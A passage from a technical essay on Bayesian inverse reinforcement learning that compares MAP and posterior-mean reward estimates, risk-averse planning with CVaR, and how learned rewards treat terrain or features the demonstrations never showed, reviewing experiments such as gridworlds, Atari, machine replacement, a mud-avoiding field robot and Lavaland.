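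The demonstrations don't rule out a₂ because, under the likelihood with β = 1, even the true reward gives a₁ a probability of only 53% in s₁. The posterior therefore gives considerable probability to rewards under which a₂ is better. A reward optimality region is convex, so the average of rewards that all make the demonstrated policy optimal also makes it optimal. The posterior mean can fall outside the region only because the posterior includes rewards from outside it.

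The priors also favour the MAP reward. Choi and Kim describe the prior mean as equal to the true reward, but that holds only for unbounded Gaussians. Restricting them to values between 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 for s₁ and 0.54 for s₅, while their peaks stay at 0.1 and 1. Taking a₁ in s₁ is optimal only if the reward of s₅ is at least 3.9 times that of s₁. This ratio is 10 at the prior's peak but less than 1.2 at its mean. The example proves that the mean can contradict the demonstrations, but it tells us little about how often this would happen with a prior that favoured neither estimate.

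### Agreement with the demonstrator or expected loss

Ramachandran and Amir had warned against the MAP reward for a different reason. IRL posteriors typically have several peaks, and the highest may not represent the others well. A peak's probability depends on its width as well as its height. Suppose a robot can stay outside a room, for a reward of 0, or enter it. The reward for entering has a 10% chance of lying between 2 and 2.1 and a 90% chance of lying between −3 and 0, with the probability spread evenly within each range. The density is 0.1/0.1 = 1 in the first range and 0.9/3 = 0.3 in the second. The MAP reward is therefore at least 2, and the robot enters, although entering is harmful with 90% probability. The mean reward is about −1.1, so a planner that uses it stays outside.

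Both objections are correct, because they apply different tests. Choi and Kim test whether the resulting policy agrees with the demonstrator, while Ramachandran and Amir test how much return it loses on average over the posterior. In the chain, the mean-reward policy disagrees with the demonstrator, but it has the highest expected return by the mean-reward theorem. It takes a₂ in s₁ because, under that posterior, s₁ may well be valuable.

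Choi and Kim object that the mean averages over infinitely many rewards that are inconsistent with the behaviour. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the posterior can be trusted. If the demonstrator is error-prone, those rewards could still be correct, and a planner should take them into account. If the demonstrator is nearly perfect, β is too low, and raising it would bring the mean back into line with the demonstrations. The MAP reward gives some protection against a badly chosen β, but only by disregarding most of the posterior, including the parts that are right.

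### What the experiments found

Choi and Kim compared the two estimates on grids where each move had a 0.3 probability of failing and going in a random direction. They divided each grid into square regions with one reward weight per region, and drew the true weights from the same distribution used as the Gaussian prior. The learner received ten 50-step trajectories from an optimal demonstrator. The table lists the value loss under the true reward, averaged over ten sets of demonstrations.

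| Grid and number of weights | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24, 36 weights | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24×24, 144 weights | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32×32, 64 weights | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32×32, 256 weights | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The MAP reward lost less value than the mean in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, on the 32×32 grid with 64 weights and a uniform prior, it lost more than four times as much. Choi and Kim describe MAP as consistently better in both value loss and distance from the true weights, but in their own results for the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights on all four grids.

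The largest gap in MAP's favour, 0.16 against 2.21, is hard to explain as a flaw in the mean itself, given the mean-reward theorem. The learner had the right prior here, so the gap must come from an inaccurate estimate of the mean, a likelihood that didn't fit the optimal demonstrator, or chance.

Later work by the same researchers suggests that the likelihood contributed to the mean's larger loss. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2015) repeated the comparison on new grids over 20 runs, and the MAP reward again had a smaller value loss than the mean. Both methods used β = 1 although the demonstrator never made a mistake. When Choi and Kim estimated β together with the reward, the estimate was much higher than 1 and the value loss fell significantly. But they tried this only with MAP, so the experiment doesn't show how well the mean would do with a suitable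 β. They also stopped sampling for the mean after 20,000 iterations, which may have been too few for the larger grids.

In the 2011 work, a simulated car race showed how a small difference between the estimates can change behaviour. The demonstrator valued reaching the goal at 1 and driving fast at 0.1. The mean weights were 0.96 and 0.32, and the MAP weights were 1.00 and 0.29, so both estimates overrated speed about threefold. The mean-reward policy spent longer driving fast around the track and took 33 steps to reach the goal, compared with 25 for the MAP policy and 20 for the demonstrator. With a second demonstrator, who preferred to drive slowly, both estimates led to the right policy.

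Results were different on Atari games. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced Bayesian REX in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. It infers a posterior from rankings of demonstrations instead of from individual actions, which avoids solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. They gave it 12 ranked demonstrations of each game, drew 200,000 samples from the posterior, and trained one policy on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward. The scores below are averages over 30 games. The last column shows T-REX, an earlier method that learns a maximum-likelihood reward from the same rankings.

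| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 586.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,032.5 |

The MAP policy's two leads are much smaller than the variation from game to game. In Enduro, a driving game, the mean-reward policy scored 3.6 times as much as the MAP policy. But T-REX, another point estimate, scored higher than both, so using a point estimate doesn't by itself explain the MAP policy's low score there. The experiments don't establish that either estimate is better. The experiments also tested every policy in the environment that produced the demonstrations, where a wrong reward has the fewest chances to cause harm.

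### The peak depends on the parametrisation

A posterior density is probability per unit of the variable the designer chose, so changing the variable can move the peak. Suppose the penalty for a crash is c, and the posterior for ln c is a normal distribution with mean ln 10 and standard deviation 1. A program that searches for the peak over ln c finds c = 10, while one that searches over c finds 10/e, or about 3.7. The second estimate is lower because a given interval of ln c covers a wider range of c at high values, which reduces the probability per unit of c there. Although the beliefs are the same, a manoeuvre that gains five units and causes one crash is worthwhile under the second estimate and not under the first. The mean penalty is about 16.5 with either variable, provided the program averages c itself.

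Maximum likelihood avoids this problem because the likelihood is not a density over rewards. But without a prior, it cannot choose between rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well, such as the families produced by potential shaping. A zero-mean Gaussian prior picks the reward in each family with the smallest sum of squares, but that choice is only a convention.

Lazzati and Metelli use the term "best-case" for methods that choose an arbitrary reward consistent with the behaviour, because the resulting policies are sure to work in a new environment only if that reward happens to be the true one. They consider this approach too optimistic and cite experiments in which such rewards failed to transfer to new environments. A MAP estimate uses a prior to make the choice less arbitrary, but the resulting plan still has no protection if the chosen reward is wrong.

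### Point estimates in 2025 and 2026

A point estimate may perform as well as a posterior in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Bajgar and colleagues compared their 2026 method with IQ-Learn, which learns a single set of action values instead of a posterior. IQ-Learn scored 20.0 on Pong and 740 on Space Invaders, while their method scored 19.7 and 701. These differences are within experimental error.

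Some recent work uses MAP estimation explicitly. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes its estimation method from Choi and Kim's 2011 work. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) applies the idea to robots that learn from human comparisons of behaviour. It centres a Gaussian prior on a designer-supplied reward and learns only a correction to that reward. In theory the prior penalises the square of the correction, but in practice the system uses a function to limit the correction's size, so the result is not exactly a MAP estimate. Even methods with a Bayesian design often compute only the posterior's maximum. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, defines a posterior over both the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs about the environment and finds only the maximum, while noting that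 standard techniques could approximate the whole posterior.

Maximum likelihood is at least as common. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses maximum-entropy IRL to find a reward that explains fraudsters' actions. For language models, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) treats learning from demonstrations as a maximum-likelihood problem in which the model's policy must be optimal for some reward. Its algorithm alternates between training the reward to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own output and training the model to produce output more like the demonstrations. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses a similar contrast to learn one explicit reward over a small set of response features, then uses that reward to rank candidate responses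 and train the model further.

Self-driving cars also use a single learned reward, though engineers may limit what depends on it. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a maximum-entropy scoring function on 1,360 hours of human driving and tested it on more than 500 miles of roads around Las Vegas. A search algorithm first proposes trajectories that are safe and make progress, and the learned function then picks the most human-like one. An error in the learned reward should therefore affect comfort more than safety. An earlier planner, DriveIRL, used the same kind of scoring function with a simpler trajectory generator, and its safety driver had to take over several times.

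## Rare, large losses that a single estimate hides

Planning with a point estimate of the reward can lead to harm even when the inference is sound. The posterior may give a realistic probability to a reward function under which a policy is disastrous, yet a risk-neutral planner can still choose that policy. The mean reward weights each possible loss by its probability, so likely small gains can outweigh an unlikely disaster. A planner that uses the MAP reward ignores every reward function except the most probable one.

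### A road and a shortcut

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a known road, which returns −10, or a shortcut, which returns −4 plus the reward for crossing some terrain. That reward has three possible values under the posterior.

| Terrain reward | Probability | Return from the shortcut | Compared with the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | −4 | 6 better |
| −5 | 25% | −9 | 1 better |
| −60 | 5% | −64 | 54 worse |

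The mean terrain reward is 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−60) = −4.25, which gives the shortcut a mean return of −8.25. The road returns −10 whatever the terrain is like, so a planner that uses the mean reward takes the shortcut. The MAP terrain reward is 0, which raises the shortcut's estimated return to −4. But the shortcut's CVaR over the worst 5% of cases is −64. VaR at the 5% quantile would not reveal this loss either, because the shortcut returns −9 or better with 95% probability. Its VaR is therefore −9, which is higher than the road's.

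If the worst value is −100 instead of −60, the shortcut's mean return falls to −10.25 and the mean-reward planner switches to the road. The switch happens at −95. It would also happen if the worst value stayed at −60 but its probability rose from 5% to about 8%, with the probability of 0 falling by the same amount. The MAP planner takes the shortcut in all these cases, and would do so even if the worst value were −1,000,000. A large change in the probabilities may not change its choice either. If the three values had probabilities of 40%, 25% and 35%, the shortcut's mean return would be −26.25, but the MAP terrain reward would still be 0.

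Taking the shortcut can be reasonable. If −60 measures the harm correctly, the shortcut saves 1.75 on average, which a vehicle that always uses the road gives up to avoid the rare, large loss. However, the mean-reward planner's choice depends on whether the worst loss is above or below 95, and demonstrations rarely determine a penalty that precisely. In the earlier delivery robot example, a hundred careful choices barely distinguished a reward of −3 for grass from one of −30.

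Repeating the trip doesn't average out the loss, because the risk is epistemic and the terrain's true reward is the same every time. Over 100 trips the road costs 1,000, while the shortcut costs 400 with 70% probability, 900 with 25% and 6,400 with 5%. If each trip instead carried an independent 5% chance of an accident, 100 trips would cost about 825, and would cost more than 1,100 only about 3% of the time. In ordinary reinforcement learning the system receives a reward after each action, but an IRL system has only the reward it inferred. The vehicle therefore wouldn't discover its mistake by driving, and someone would have to notice the damage and correct the mistake.

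A planner that works from samples may also miss the rare case. Twenty samples from this posterior have a 36% chance of not including −60, and the shortcut's estimated mean return is then about −5.3. They have a 26% chance of including it at least twice, and the planner then almost always chooses the road. With so few samples, the choice of route depends partly on chance. With 2,000 samples, the estimated mean would usually be within 0.6 of the correct −8.25.

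### A machine that is never repaired

In 2020 Brown and colleagues tested risk-neutral planning on machine replacement, a standard problem in research on planning with uncertain parameters. A factory owns many machines with expensive parts. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, but letting a machine age may cause damage whose cost is uncertain. Brown and colleagues credit the problem to Delage and Mannor (2010). According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor looked for the highest return that a policy could guarantee with a chosen probability, such as 99%, when the parameters are uncertain.

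Brown and colleagues used four states for the stages of ageing, and in each state the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The discount factor was 0.95, and a machine was equally likely to start in any state. They used no demonstrations and specified a prior over the costs, which they suggest could come from historical data or similar tasks. The cost of replacing parts followed a normal distribution, while the cost of doing nothing followed a gamma distribution with a low mean and a tail that grew as the machine aged.

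The mean of a gamma distribution is the product of its two parameters, shape and scale. With a shape of 4 and a scale of 0.5, the mean cost is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and a cost above 20 practically never occurs. With a shape of 0.04 and a scale of 50, the mean is still 2, but the standard deviation is 10 and the cost exceeds 20 about 3% of the time. A planner that uses only the mean treats these two distributions identically.

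Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from their prior. The policy that was optimal for the mean reward never repaired a machine in any state, because doing nothing was cheaper on average. They compared it with a policy that maximised CVaR over the worst 1% of cases, which here means the 20 worst reward functions. This policy always repaired machines in the oldest state and sometimes repaired them in the two middle states. Repairing only some of the time makes sense as a hedge, because a factory that repairs half of its machines in a given state halves its exposure to the unknown cost of neglecting them. Policies between the two extremes gave up a small amount of expected return for a large improvement in the worst cases.

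This experiment shows that a mean-reward planner can choose complete neglect when the danger is present in the distribution it started from. It doesn't show that neglect usually gives a higher return on average, because that result follows from the penalties the researchers chose. The risk-averse policy was also certain to do better in the worst cases, because the researchers computed it by maximising CVaR over the same 2,000 samples on which they judged it. The experiment does estimate, for one set of distributions, how much average return the risk-averse policy gives up for that protection.

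Brown and colleagues did not test the MAP reward, but it would understate the cost of neglect even more than the mean does, because the peak of a gamma distribution is always below its mean. For the second machine above, where the cost exceeds 20 about 3% of the time, the peak is at zero, so a MAP planner would plan as if neglect cost nothing.

The shape of the tail matters as well as the amount of uncertainty. In *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, Yu and Xu (2015) tested a 50-state version in which all the uncertain costs were Gaussian, and they designed the last two states to be risky. In the last state, not repairing had a mean cost of 100 and a variance of 800, while repairing had a mean cost of 130 and a variance of 10. For a single decision there, not repairing is the more expensive choice about 15% of the time. In the worst 5% of cases for each choice,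 not repairing costs about 158 on average and repairing about 137, so the extra cost is moderate rather than disastrous. Even so, Yu and Xu reported that their more cautious strategy performed better in simulation than one based on mean costs.

Researchers still use machine replacement as a test problem, though not always with uncertain rewards. In *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025), the uncertainty is about how quickly machines deteriorate. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to a posterior over both transitions and rewards.

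### Three simulated robots

In 2021, Javed and colleagues extended this kind of test to simulated robots whose dynamics the learner did not know. As in the factory test, they gave the learner a distribution over rewards, so errors in inferring the distribution could not affect the results. Each task offers a choice whose reward is good on average but might be bad.

| Task and risky choice | Mean reward | Most probable reward | Worst reward |
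|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: one unit left of the centre | +0.4 | Seven values tie | −0.2 (probability 1 in 7) |
| Pointmass: crossing the grey terrain | +5 | +50 (40%) | −500 (5%) |
| Reacher: entering the uncertain region | +1.4 | +2 (80%) | −2 (10%) |

In the CartPole task described earlier, a cart balances a pole and its reward is b times its position. Javed and colleagues replaced the continuous range of b with seven equally probable values, from −1 to 0.2 in steps of 0.2. Moving left increases the reward under five of these values, makes no difference under one and reduces it under one. As they gave more weight to the worst 5% of cases, the learned policies did better in those cases but had a lower expected return.

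The pointmass robot is a single point that pushes itself across a plane towards a goal. It pays a penalty at each step that grows with its distance from the goal. Grey terrain lies in the way, which Javed and colleagues compare to grass that is probably easy to cross but may hide mud or holes. The value of being on the terrain has this distribution:

| Value | −500 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
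| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

These values are bonuses, so a positive number makes the terrain attractive. The formula printed in the paper subtracts them, but the text describes the terrain as favourable on average with a small chance of being highly unfavourable, which is true only if the values are added.

The other four values contribute +30 to the mean and the −500 subtracts 25, which leaves +5. A mean-reward planner would therefore find the terrain attractive as long as the worst value stayed above −600. The MAP value, +50, is ten times the mean and would stay the same however bad the worst value became. In the experiment, policies trained mainly on the average return drove the robot straight through the terrain. With more weight on the worst 4% of cases, the robot kept partly clear of it, and the most cautious policies avoided it almost entirely by taking a longer path.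 However, training only on the worst cases was unstable and produced a policy that did worse, both on average and in the worst cases, than one that gave the average a weight of 20%.

In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target and is penalized for the tip's distance from it. While the tip is inside a marked region, the reward has an 80% chance of a bonus of 2, a 10% chance of a penalty of 2, and a 10% chance of no change. The arm entered the region in a smaller share of episodes as Javed and colleagues gave more weight to the worst 10% of cases.

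Only the pointmass task has a loss that is large compared with the possible gains. In CartPole, the worst reward for being left of the centre is half the size of the mean reward there. In Reacher, the penalty is the same size as the bonus and one-eighth as probable, so many users would want the arm to enter the region. Javed and colleagues suggest that the region could stand for part of a table where the arm might damage itself or break something, but a penalty of 2 seems too small for that. CartPole and Reacher show that a planner's attitude to risk changes what a robot does, but they are weak evidence that the mean-reward policy was unsafe.

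None of the three tasks has a true reward function to check the policies against. Javed and colleagues judged each policy by the distribution it was trained on, so the results can't show which policy would have done better in practice. They also didn't run a MAP policy. In the pointmass and Reacher tasks, the MAP reward gives a stronger incentive to take the risk than the mean reward does. In CartPole, all seven values of b are equally probable, so the MAP reward is undefined without a tie-breaking rule.

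### Where a learned posterior gets its tail

In all of these experiments the researchers chose distributions with bad tails, so we can't infer from them how often a posterior inferred from demonstrations would contain a rare, very large loss. That frequency depends largely on the prior, and the Gaussian prior in Bajgar and colleagues' gridworlds made such losses very unlikely.

For example, suppose the delivery robot's designer believes that grass has a reward of −10 with 95% probability and −100 with 5% probability, and that paving has a reward of 0. With β = 2, a demonstrator would choose paving almost every time under either value, so after a thousand such choices the probability of −100 is still 5%. The robot then has to either cross the grass or take a detour with a reward of −20. The MAP reward for grass is −10 and the mean is −14.5, so both planners cross, with a 5% chance of losing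 100. If the designer had started with a probability of 15% for −100, the mean would be −23.5 and the mean-reward planner would take the detour. If the designer had left −100 out of the prior, its probability would have stayed at zero whatever the demonstrations were, and even a risk-averse planner would have crossed. The designer of a real system also has to decide which large losses are possible, so specifying the tail by hand is less artificial than it looks.

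Some designers unintentionally limit the tail by giving every candidate's feature weights a unit norm, which prevents any single step from having an extreme reward unless the features are extreme. Losses can still accumulate over a long episode, as they did in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020), which inferred a posterior for the Atari game Beam Rider from ranked demonstrations. A policy that did nothing for almost 100,000 steps had a higher predicted mean return (102.5) than any of four partly trained players, but it had a VaR of −1,557.1 at the 5% quantile and a true score of 0.

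## Situations the demonstrations never showed

A risk-neutral planner accepts rare, large losses, and it can also cause harm in situations where its demonstrations provide no evidence. For example, a field robot whose demonstrator drove only on grass and asphalt may later reach mud. Its reward function has to assign mud some value, and a planner that uses a point estimate relies on that value as much as on values supported by many demonstrations.

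### Why the posterior equals the prior

Write v for the weights of all the features the demonstrator could have met, and u for the weight of a feature that no available sequence of actions could have reached. The Boltzmann likelihood depends on the reward only through Q*. No route leads to the unreachable feature, so u doesn't affect Q* in any demonstrated state, and P(D | u, v) = P(D | v). The posterior is then

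P(u, v | D) ∝ P(D | v) P(u, v)

If the prior treats the two independently, P(u, v) is P(u)P(v), and adding up over all values of v leaves

P(u | D) = P(u)

A million demonstrations would make v more precise and leave u exactly where the prior put it.

If the prior links the features, however, demonstrations of one can change the estimate for another. Suppose a designer believes that gravel is about as bad as grass, give or take 2. If the demonstrations show that grass has a weight of about −3, the posterior for gravel will also centre on about −3, with a standard deviation of at least 2. But the demonstrations contain no information about whether the two terrains are alike, so the accuracy of this estimate depends on the designer's belief.

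When the demonstrations don't determine a feature's reward weight, the point estimate depends on the method. The mean reward uses the prior mean, and the MAP reward uses the prior's peak. In maximum likelihood, every value of the weight fits the demonstrations equally well, so an optimizer usually leaves it at its starting value. A neural network that computes rewards from camera images will output some number for an image unlike any in its training data, but training does not constrain that number.

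Many designers centre the prior on zero, or start the search there, but this choice affects how the planner treats terrain the demonstrations never showed. Suppose a task has a fixed number of steps and every cell in the demonstrations is grass or asphalt. Rewards of −1 for grass and 0 for asphalt predict the same behaviour as 0 for grass and +1 for asphalt, because they differ only by a constant. If mud has a reward of 0, it is as good as asphalt in the first case and as bad as grass in the second. A Gaussian prior centred on zero favours −0.5 for grass and +0.5 for asphalt, which puts mud halfway between them. The planner would then drive through mud to avoid grass, although the demonstrator never had a chance to drive on mud.

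### Evidence from a detour

A demonstrator may also fail to visit a place that was within reach, and the posterior there usually does differ from the prior. Suppose the direct route to a goal crosses some unknown terrain, and a detour costs 4 more. The reward for crossing is equally likely to be 0, −15 or −50, and β = 1. The demonstrator takes the detour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(w+4))

where w is the reward for crossing. This is 0.018 if w is 0 and almost exactly 1 for the other two values. After one detour, the probability that the terrain is harmless falls from 33% to about 1%, although the demonstrator never touched it. However, −15 and −50 remain equally probable, at just under 50% each.

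This inference requires a model of where each action leads, because the learner has to work out which outcomes the demonstrator passed up. Some approximate methods don't use such a model. Bajgar and colleagues criticise AVRIL, a fast Bayesian method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, for updating its beliefs only about states that appear in the demonstrations. They argue that this loses much of the advantage of IRL over copying actions.

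Bajgar and colleagues adapted AVRIL to use known dynamics and tested it on a nine-cell grid, with a reward of 100 at the goal and −30 at an obstacle. The demonstrator walked around the obstacle five times. In five of the nine cells, AVRIL's posterior had a standard deviation below 0.2, when it should have been between 40 and 64. Raising one setting from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to below 0.001 in eight cells, while lowering it to 0.1 left the posterior essentially the same as the prior. The overconfident posteriors would have given a risk-averse planner almost no risk to avoid. Bajgar and colleagues' alternative method can also learn only where it has data, so they recommend training it on extra transitions from outside the demonstrations.

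Their simplest example, from 2026, has a single tile with an unknown reward. The learner's prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, while every other reward is known to within about 0.1. From the bottom right corner, a robot can go up through the tile to reach the goal sooner, or go left around it. The learner has only one demonstration, which would make sense whichever of these routes is better.

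| How the learner values the tile | Going up, through the tile | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 8.0 | Cross (going left is worth 5.2) |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | 2.7 | Go around |

Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value from 8.0 to 2.7, a drop of 5.3. Under the prior alone, with a standard deviation of 10 and the example's discount factor of 0.8, the drop would be about 16. So the demonstration must have reduced the tile's standard deviation to roughly 3, even though it didn't show which route was better.

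Because uncertainty remains, the choice depends on how cautious the planner is. If it subtracts one standard deviation instead of two, crossing is worth about 5.35, still slightly more than the detour. The example shows why a mean-reward planner crosses an unknown tile, but it doesn't show that crossing is a mistake. If the tile's reward is close to the posterior mean, the detour earns 2.8 less than crossing.

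### A robot that preferred mud to grass

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) tested a case in which the demonstrator could not have encountered the dangerous terrain, which was mud. A four-wheeled robot was simulated in a village with grass, asphalt and mud. A person drove it by remote control in an area without mud, staying almost entirely on asphalt to show a preference for roads.

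The baseline was maximum-entropy IRL, which adjusts the weights until the model's feature counts match the demonstrator's. On a map without mud, both counts for mud are always zero, so the weight for mud stayed at its starting value of 0. The learned weights were 0.567 for asphalt, 0 for mud and −0.304 for grass, which made mud preferable to grass.

Ellis and colleagues compared this with a Bayesian method that considers 64 reward functions, one for each way of giving the three terrains weights of −2, −1, 0 or 1. The method measures the uncertainty about each terrain's weight on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain). If the uncertainty reaches a chosen threshold, the terrain gets the lowest permitted weight, −2. Otherwise it gets its posterior mean. They ran the method with a nearly uniform prior and again with a prior that can express a preference between terrains.

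The table gives the share of time the robot spent in mud on three test routes, followed by its path length. Each entry is an average of five runs.

| Route | Maximum-entropy IRL | Bayesian, nearly uniform prior | Bayesian, informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31%, length 327 | 21%, length 336 | 6%, length 343 |
| 2 | 17%, length 267 | 0%, length 436 | 0%, length 431 |
| 3 | 90%, length 465 | 0%, length 455 | 0%, length 493 |

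The Bayesian versions spent less time in mud on every route and avoided it completely on two. This made the robot's path more than 60% longer on the second route, but on the third, the version with the nearly uniform prior found a slightly shorter path with no mud.

The "risk-averse" robot in Ellis and colleagues' experiment was planning for the mean reward. They set the threshold for uncertain terrain at 0.99, but the uncertainty about mud was only 0.981 with the nearly uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one. The rule for uncertain terrain therefore never applied, and mud's weights of −0.687 and −1.253 were posterior means. These figures don't support Ellis and colleagues' explanation that the robot avoided mud because the uncertainty about it was high.

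With the nearly uniform prior, mud's low weight came from the prior. The four permitted values average −0.5, and the prior rules out reward functions that rate all three terrains equally. Because asphalt's weight was almost certainly 1, this excluded the case where grass and mud were also 1, which lowered mud's mean to −0.687. Grass had a mean of −0.258, so the robot preferred it to mud. The experiment is therefore good evidence against leaving an unseen weight at its starting value, but it doesn't show that risk-averse planning is better than planning for the mean.

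A threshold on uncertainty can also go wrong. Ellis and colleagues note that lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2 under the nearly uniform prior. The robot would then have been cautious about mud, but it would have treated grass the same way. The simulator supplied the correct label for each terrain, so the robot always knew which terrain was mud.

### An arm that crossed an unknown region

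The field robot's baseline relied on a starting value, but a mean estimated from samples can also be wrong by chance. In 2021 Javed and colleagues trained the two-jointed Reacher arm from five pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair labelled. In these demonstrations, the marked region was never near the target and the arm never entered the region. In the test environments the target's position was random, so the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

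The reward had only two features, being at the target and being in the region. The learner used Bayesian REX to infer the reward from the comparisons. The likelihood in Bayesian REX depends on the total reward of each demonstration in a pair, so a feature can affect it only if the two demonstrations contain different amounts of that feature. This makes the method more likely to miss unseen features than one based on Q*. If the arm never entered the region, the comparisons contain no evidence about the region's value, even if the arm could have entered it.

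Every sampled reward gave the target a strongly positive weight, while the region's weight varied between −1 and +1. Both the mean reward and the maximum-likelihood reward gave the region a positive weight, but the demonstrations can't have determined that sign. Each candidate's weights had a unit norm, so a candidate with a region weight of +0.5 has a counterpart with −0.5 and the same target weight, which fits the comparisons equally well. If the prior also gives them equal probability, the exact posterior mean for the region is zero. The positive mean probably arose by chance in the sampling, and the positive maximum-likelihood weight was probably left over from the start of the search.

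Javed and colleagues also tested three methods that imitate the demonstrator without planning for a posterior over rewards. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and RAIL adds to this an aversion to aleatoric risk. The results below are averages over three random seeds and 100 test episodes of 200 steps, with one standard deviation.

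| Method | Steps in the unseen region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| Maximum-likelihood reward | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
| Mean reward | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| Risk-averse | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

The risk-averse policy's objective put 15% of the weight on the average return and 85% on the CVaR over the worst 10% of rewards. The policy spent about an eighth as long in the region as the mean-reward policy and slightly longer at the target, so in this test its caution did not hurt its performance. GAIL and RAIL avoided the region almost as well, but they rarely reached the target, so their short time in the region doesn't show that they handled the uncertainty any better.

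The standard deviations are larger than most of the averages, which suggests that a minority of episodes account for much of the time in the region. For example, the mean-reward policy's figures would fit an arm that stayed out of the region in seven of eight episodes and spent about a hundred steps there in the other. If the region can break the arm, that pattern is worse than an average of 13.5 steps suggests. With only three seeds, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The comparison also measures steps, not damage, and would favour the mean-reward policy if the region turned out to be valuable.

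Correcting the sampling accident would not have made the mean-reward policy safe. With a weight of exactly zero, the arm would not have sought out the region, but it would have passed through whenever the region lay on the shortest path.

### Lavaland

The best-known experiment on this problem starts from a reward function that a person wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function on a map of grass and dirt, where it works, but she never thinks about lava. If the robot then encounters lava, it may follow her reward function straight across.

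Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that the designer probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour on the training map. Let w̃ be the written weights, w the intended ones and φ̃ the expected feature counts of a robot that follows w̃ on that map. The likelihood is then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

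where β now expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every reward that the designer might have written. The likelihood is therefore the same for every lava weight. Even if the designer wrote a specific number for lava, the robot should disregard it, because that number had no effect on anything she tested.

This is closely related to IRL. One of the two approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use is equivalent to running maximum-entropy IRL on β imaginary demonstrations, each with feature counts φ̃. The more the robot trusts the designer, the more of these demonstrations there are. The robot then samples possible intended rewards from the posterior and plans for the worst of them.

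They tested this on gridworlds that they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, under four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot perceives | How the written reward can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Its lava weight was never tested |
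| Two sensors | Three indicators from each of two sensors | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 measurements per cell, with no lava indicator | A reward predictor fitted to the known terrains gives lava an arbitrary value |
| Classifier | A label of dirt, grass or target for every cell | The classifier may label lava as the target |

In the first condition, the robot that inferred the intended reward entered lava less often than the one that followed the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the written rewards for the two simpler conditions at random, so any weight on lava in those rewards was meaningless.

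The two-sensor condition is ambiguous in a different way. The sensors always agree on the training maps, so behaviour there depends only on the sum of the two weights for each terrain. Suppose the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. Lava registers as grass on the first sensor and as target on the second, so a lava cell is worth −0.2 if all the weight is on the first sensor and 1 if it is all on the second. The real target registers as target on both, so it is worth 1 either way. The cautious robot therefore heads for the real target, but a robot that takes the written reward literally may go to the lava if it is closer and that reward relies on the second sensor.

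The other two conditions are more realistic, because a designer who forgets about lava is unlikely to build a lava detector. With raw observations, each terrain produces its own random pattern of 50 measurements. The researchers collected 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and the target, and fitted a linear function that predicted rewards of 0.1, −0.2 and 1. Its prediction for lava depends on how lava's measurements happen to compare with those of the known terrains. But many other linear functions produce the same behaviour on the training map and predict different rewards for lava, so the cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as in the simpler conditions.

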